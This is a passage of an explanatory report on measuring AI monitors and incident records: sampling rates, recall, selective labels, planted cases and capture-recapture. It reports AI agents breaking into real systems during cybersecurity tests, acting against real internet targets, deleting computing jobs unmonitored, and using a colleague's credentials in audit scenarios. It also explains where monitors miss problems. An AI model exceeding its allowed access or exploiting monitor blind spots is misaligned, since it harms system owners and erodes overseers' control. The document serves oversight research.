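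### When a warning changes the outcome

In these examples, somebody could still look up the truth about an unchecked case, but sometimes acting on a prediction makes that impossible. In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective-labels problem and illustrated it with bail decisions. Researchers can see whether a defendant committed a crime after being released, but nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have committed one if released. An algorithm that predicts crime can therefore only be checked on people whom judges chose to release.

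Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution that uses differences between judges. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 60%, and the court assigns cases at random. Researchers can take the defendants the lenient judge released and let the algorithm choose which of them to detain, until 60% of all that judge's defendants remain free. They can then compare the crime rate in this group with the rate among the defendants the strict judge released. They know every outcome they need because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm chooses from.

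Medical risk models raise the same problem, because doctors treat the patients a model flags as high-risk. If the treatment works, the predicted illness never occurs and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, asked when it is enough to track only untreated patients.

Suppose that, without treatment, 5% of 100 low-risk patients and 50% of 100 high-risk patients would fall ill, or 27.5% overall. Doctors treat 10 of the first group and 80 of the second. That leaves 90 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients untreated, and about 13% of them fall ill. This is only about half the true overall rate, but within each risk group the untreated patients still fall ill at rates of 5% and 50%. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the outcome at each level of predicted risk instead of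 the model's overall accuracy.

This works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would have happened without it. The second is that doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, doctors might treat the frailest high-risk patients, so that only 40% of the untreated ones fall ill, when 50% of all high-risk patients would have done so without treatment. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 55%, the true rate has presumably risen to 65%, which is the same 15-point increase. If doctors come to trust the model more and start treating different patients, the bias may change and hide a real deterioration or create the appearance of one.

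Feng and colleagues also require the data used to update a model to be separate from the data used to monitor it. They tested their method on a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. When the calculator was not updated, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version remained accurate. The method has little power for kinds of patients that doctors almost always treat, because there are hardly any untreated patients of those kinds to observe.

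An AI monitor that blocks every action above some threshold is an extreme case of this problem, because none of the blocked actions has an outcome to check. Reviewers can often tell from the transcript whether a blocked action would have been harmful, so they can check those cases in the ordinary way. If an action's effects are hard to predict, they may have to run it in an isolated copy of the system.

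### What developers report about deployed monitors

Developers often monitor only a sample of their traffic, so a problem can go unnoticed because it occurred in traffic that no monitor read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site ai.rud.is, reports that the share of internal traffic Anthropic's offline monitors read ranges from 100% for one type to 0.02% for another. The cyber incidents that contributed to a higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

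A monitor that reads only 0.2% of calls to a model will miss 99.8% of problems confined to a single call, even if it never misjudges a call it reads. A problem that runs through 500 calls is much easier to catch, because there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. Sampling at 0.2% can still be enough to measure a common problem. Out of ten million calls, it yields 20,000, from which a rate of one in a hundred can be estimated accurately.

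Anthropic's researchers read about 50 trajectories a week after a second stage has removed likely false alarms. Their review can show how often the remaining flags are correct, but estimating recall would also require checking a random sample of unflagged trajectories. Monitoring all internal use, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, does not remove this need, because a monitor can read everything and still miss most of the problems.

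Another case in the same risk report shows that even a very large number of chats can provide little evidence. For eleven months, until April 2026, a setting switched off the biological-weapons classifiers for contractors giving feedback on Anthropic's models. It also stopped the system from recording which messages the classifiers would have flagged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

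That is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it covers the other exchanges only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise misuse. A random sample would not help much. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found no misuse, the true rate could still be 0.1%, or about 133,000 exchanges. The red-teaming exercises could provide a better test. If Anthropic knows how many of them involved harmful requests, it can calculate what share Sonnet 5 flagged, though contractors with real harmful intentions might write differently. Dividing 1,197 by 133 million would be a mistake, because the first figure counts transcripts and the second counts exchanges.

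Anthropic has also reported an incident that its own search missed. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

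Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage filtered these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is a useful check, but a search with a recall of only 40% could plausibly have done so if each incident had the same independent chance of being found. The known incidents also came from the same outside partner's tests, so they may not resemble incidents elsewhere. The result is still much stronger evidence than the July scan, which left out many kinds of transcript that the wider search included.

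Figures like these are easy to misread when a document does not define what they cover. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs included, and whether the company could say that the three incidents were the only ones. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic corrected an earlier description of a test to say that the test had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Recall measured on one component may be higher or lower than the full system's, depending on what the other parts catch or discard.

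### What incident collections contain

An incident enters a public collection only if somebody notices and discloses it, so the collection can grow faster even when there are fewer incidents. If 1,000 incidents happen in a year, and people notice 10% of them and disclose half of those, the collection gains 50 entries. If incidents fall to 750 the next year but people notice 20% and still disclose half of those, it gains 75.

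The OECD runs a collection based on news reports. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about Anthropic's own risk report. Such an entry depends on the company choosing to publish, so a similar event at a company that published nothing would not appear. Disclosure can also come long after the event, as with the January incident that Anthropic found in August.

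One disclosure can prompt others. According to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began its review two days after another company disclosed an incident, and the earliest of the three incidents then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic originally said it began the review on July 23 and identified all three incidents the next day. A cluster of reports from one summer may therefore partly reflect when companies started looking.

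Developers' own collections have the same limits. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) describes misuse of the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026, but presents only "some of those cases". Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives complete counts for one kind of report. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abusive images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. The second number could rise because there was more new material or because the classifier had improved, and neither number includes material that both methods missed.

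Calculating an incident rate requires a count of the cases in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had such a count for an incident in its own testing that it reported in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and models acted against real targets on the internet in 10 of those runs. The rate for that challenge was therefore 8%, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. This is not the rate for ordinary use, but a collection of incidents alone could not provide a rate for any setting.

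Recorded incidents, like successful attacks, still prove that a kind of failure can happen. They often show how it happened, and developers can use them to test their monitors.

### Planted cases and separate routes of detection

Planting problems in a monitor's traffic avoids the long search for rare ones. In the earlier example, reviewers would have had to read about 30,000 unflagged transcripts, three times as many as the example contained, to find 100 missed problems. If a tester instead inserts 100 transcripts with a known problem and the monitor flags 80, its recall on these cases is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 87%. But a monitor may be better or worse at catching planted problems than real ones.

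Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, made planted cases more realistic by starting from real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway through and had a language model play the user and steer the conversation towards a chosen situation, such as one where the coding agent's own password fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file. A judge compared these continued sessions with other real sessions and picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch.

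Across 900 such tests of three models, the chosen behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of cases, depending on the situation and the model. Averaging these rates would not show how often agents misbehave in real use, because the researchers chose the situations and gave each one equal weight. Lim and Neo were testing the agents, but a developer could run a monitor on the same transcripts to see which bad transcripts it flags. That would measure recall only for behaviours that somebody had thought to plant. Mohl and colleagues also planted flaws while developing their scanners, because natural ones were scarce, but left the planted flaws out of the final scores.

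Evaluators who replay real incidents don't have to invent the problem. Anthropic tested several safeguards on the incidents from its cybersecurity tests. The classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A new set of offline monitors caught the others but missed one. Two out of three is compatible with a recall anywhere between 9% and 99%. Anthropic had also seen the incidents before it tested the new monitors, so they may do worse on the next incident. The company acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not predict these incidents, because no exercise had combined the same circumstances.

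Problems that nobody anticipated have to be found some other way. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several routes besides automatic monitoring, including staff who notice something in ordinary use, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and reports from outside users. One incident in the August report was discovered only because an agent that no monitor covered had deleted a large number of computing jobs. A less visible action, such as copying a file, might have gone unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believed the deletion was a mistake but could not confirm this because there was no record to check.

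When two methods look for problems in the same traffic, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many problems both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose a monitor finds 40 problems, staff and users independently report 30, and 20 are on both lists. The monitor found 20 of the 30 reported problems, so its recall is about 67% and the total is about 40 / 0.67, or 60. The two lists contain 50 different problems, so both missed about 10.

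The calculation assumes that a problem found by one route is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both routes tend to find the obvious problems, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If there were another 60 problems that neither route could detect, the two lists would be the same, but the monitor's recall would be 33%.
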